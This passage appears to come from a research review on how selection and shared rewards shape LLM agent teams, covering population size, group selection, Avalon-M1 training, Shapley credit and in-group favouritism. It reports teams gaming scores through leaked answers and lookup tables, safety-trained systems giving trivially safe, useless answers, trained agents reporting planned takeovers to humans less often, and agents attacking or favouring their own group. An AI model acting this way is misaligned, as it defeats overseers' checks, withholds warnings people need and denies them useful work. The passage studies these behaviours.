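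In a population of 30, whose members met at randomly formed tables, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its share. The winner changed once the population reached seven or eight. In a larger population, agents also copy from other tables, so a model that ruins its own table can lose out to one whose table succeeded. Population size also affects how easily a new type takes over. The winner also changed under weak selection, and when the researchers left out one of the candidates.

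An operator who promotes the top earner in each team would repeat the single-table case many times. Comparing agents across teams avoids the worst effects, but it wasn't enough to preserve cooperation in the groups of 64 that Willis and colleagues simulated.

*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026) directly compares selection of groups with selection of individuals. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while those that evolved under group selection stayed prosocial. This study is the closest match to the operator's scheme, and its result is what the theory predicts for a trait that puts the individual that has it at a disadvantage. "Prosocial" here could mean helping others, showing restraint or punishing free-riders.

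### Teams trained on one score

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents on a shared reward. A single model with 120 billion parameters plays every role. As chief executive, it reads the task and hires up to eight specialists, which share files and a message board. After each run, training raises or lowers the probability of everything the members wrote, depending on the team's total reward, without estimating each member's contribution. A deadline rewards teams for working in parallel.

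The teams became more organised during training. In software projects, the proportion of hires who led others rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Fewer teams began by giving each agent its own component to write, and more set up a sequence of building, testing and reviewing. Agents also offered one another more help. The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent.

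This is training on a group reward rather than group selection, and because every member runs on the same model, one member's settings can't spread at another's expense. A member can still contribute little, like the lazy reasoner in the planner-and-reasoner system. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as a whole team, it recovered about four-fifths of the team's advantage, so much of the gain came from extra computation. The team's clearer advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

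Some other methods combine the team's reward with an estimate of each member's contribution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes one that uses the Shapley value, the average amount an agent adds to the total when members join in random order. This should discourage laziness, but it can also discourage restraint. In the five-agent harvest model with everyone at full effort, each agent's Shapley value is 2, and an agent that stops work gets 0, yet the total would rise if one agent stopped. An operator would have to give the team's total enough weight to offset this incentive to keep working.

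*EVOCHAMBER* (2026) is one of two further systems that change their teams between tasks. It keeps a pool of agents that work in teams of three. When a team fails or its members disagree, they discuss what went wrong, and the system passes the lesson to weaker agents in the pool. But it selects agents on individual performance, cloning those that excel at one type of task and retiring those whose own scores stay below the pool's average. If an agent's score leaves out what it did for its team-mates, the system could retire a useful helper.

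In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a supervising model revises the roles and rules of one team before the next begins. For example, when later teams kept losing earlier insights, it introduced a shared summary and required every new team to read it. It also created a "Challenger" to test claims that a program could not run any faster. The supervising model changes the design of the whole team through deliberate revision rather than selection among rival teams.

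### How teams have gamed their scores

Language-model teams have also scored well without doing what the score was meant to reward. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites multi-agent systems with a safety objective that came to give trivially safe, useless answers. It also notes that when systems improve by reflecting on their own results, the same model often both proposes a change and judges it. A flaw in the model's judgement could then survive every round.

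Zarov and colleagues list several kinds of reward hack in their training tasks, including leaked reference answers, solutions that an agent could recover from its surroundings, and lookup tables. Team members who share a reward have no reason to stop a team-mate from using such a hack, and a shared message board could spread it quickly.

In Zarov and colleagues' safety tests, members of trained teams almost never agreed to do anything harmful, and at least 99 per cent of the engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. However, trained team members became less likely to tell a human about a planned takeover or cyberattack. In the third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and later recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. The market with a charge per token shows that unrewarded behaviour can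 decline as a side effect. Even so, it isn't clear what these teams would have lost by reporting, apart from a little time before the deadline.

### Whether team-mates suppress one another

Nobody seems to have measured suppression inside language-model teams that train on a shared score. It is possible in the *Avalon-M1* teams, where the chief executive can dismiss a specialist at any time or take away its tools, and anyone can mute a channel. Dismissing an agent that wastes the team's time would be close to policing, while shutting out one that works more slowly would be exclusion. Either could raise the team's score. The findings on reviews and offers of help suggest that the teams improved mainly in other ways, but a team can become more helpful towards some members while excluding others.

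Language models attack one another in simulations that allow it. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents struggled to survive in a shared world, and attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of their actions even under moderate pressure. When every agent survived but only some could reproduce, attacks stopped completely. The agents had no instructions about how to behave, so the difference came mostly from how the model responded to the situation, not from the removal of aggressive agents. In both cases, agents succeeded individually rather than as a group. The rules of a contest can therefore encourage or prevent attacks before any selection takes place.

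Some experiments also allow punishment. Agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) shared a common resource, chose whom to punish, and voted on a rule that guided the next round. The researchers did not copy or replace the language-model agents, so the group's rule changed but its membership did not.

An operator could test for suppression by training two sets of teams, one of which can't dismiss members or restrict their tools. If the restricted teams score just as well, suppression probably wasn't important. If they do worse, the other teams' records of who was dismissed and what each had been doing should help to distinguish policing from exclusion.

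### Favouring one's own group

Selection between groups can favour agents that help their team-mates and neglect everyone else, which would be a problem if the operator later needs teams to work together. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) measured such favouritism in 18 models. The study involved no selection, so it shows only a tendency that could make the problem worse.

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw a record of the gifts it had made and received. It then made a separate choice in which it could also keep points for itself. Favouritism is the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider.

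When giving took no points from the agent, the group's name alone produced strong favouritism, with a median of about six points among the models that showed the effect. When agents could keep the points, the median fell to about two, but in that case the ten rounds of experience added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents also favoured strangers with the same group name.

The agents were mostly copying what they had seen. When Chen replaced the real record with one showing both groups sharing equally, favouritism fell to nearly zero. When the record showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent did the same. If selection between teams makes members help one another more, each member will see more of that help and may become more partial to its own side, without further selection. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens.

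The newest models in the study seem less prone to favouring their own group. GPT-6 Astra divided its points equally in 590 of 592 decisions after real rounds of play, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split theirs almost evenly. But Astra responded strongly to an invented record of two groups that each favoured their own, so it may stay fair only while the agents around it are fair.

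Favouritism can also divide a single team. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes agents that were told each member's supposed model family and had to agree on an answer to a science question. In one case, an agent running on Qwen had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong answer, citing their shared family. It later adopted the wrong answer too. The group elected the other agent as leader and got the question wrong.

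A team score would penalise this kind of favouritism, because the team loses when its members back the wrong answer. But it would not penalise a team for withholding a useful result from a rival, and it would reward withholding if the operator ranks teams against one another. Including other teams' results in the score would reduce that incentive. Records of individual behaviour may also help. When Chen's agents chose between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider, and the four smallest favoured the group member.
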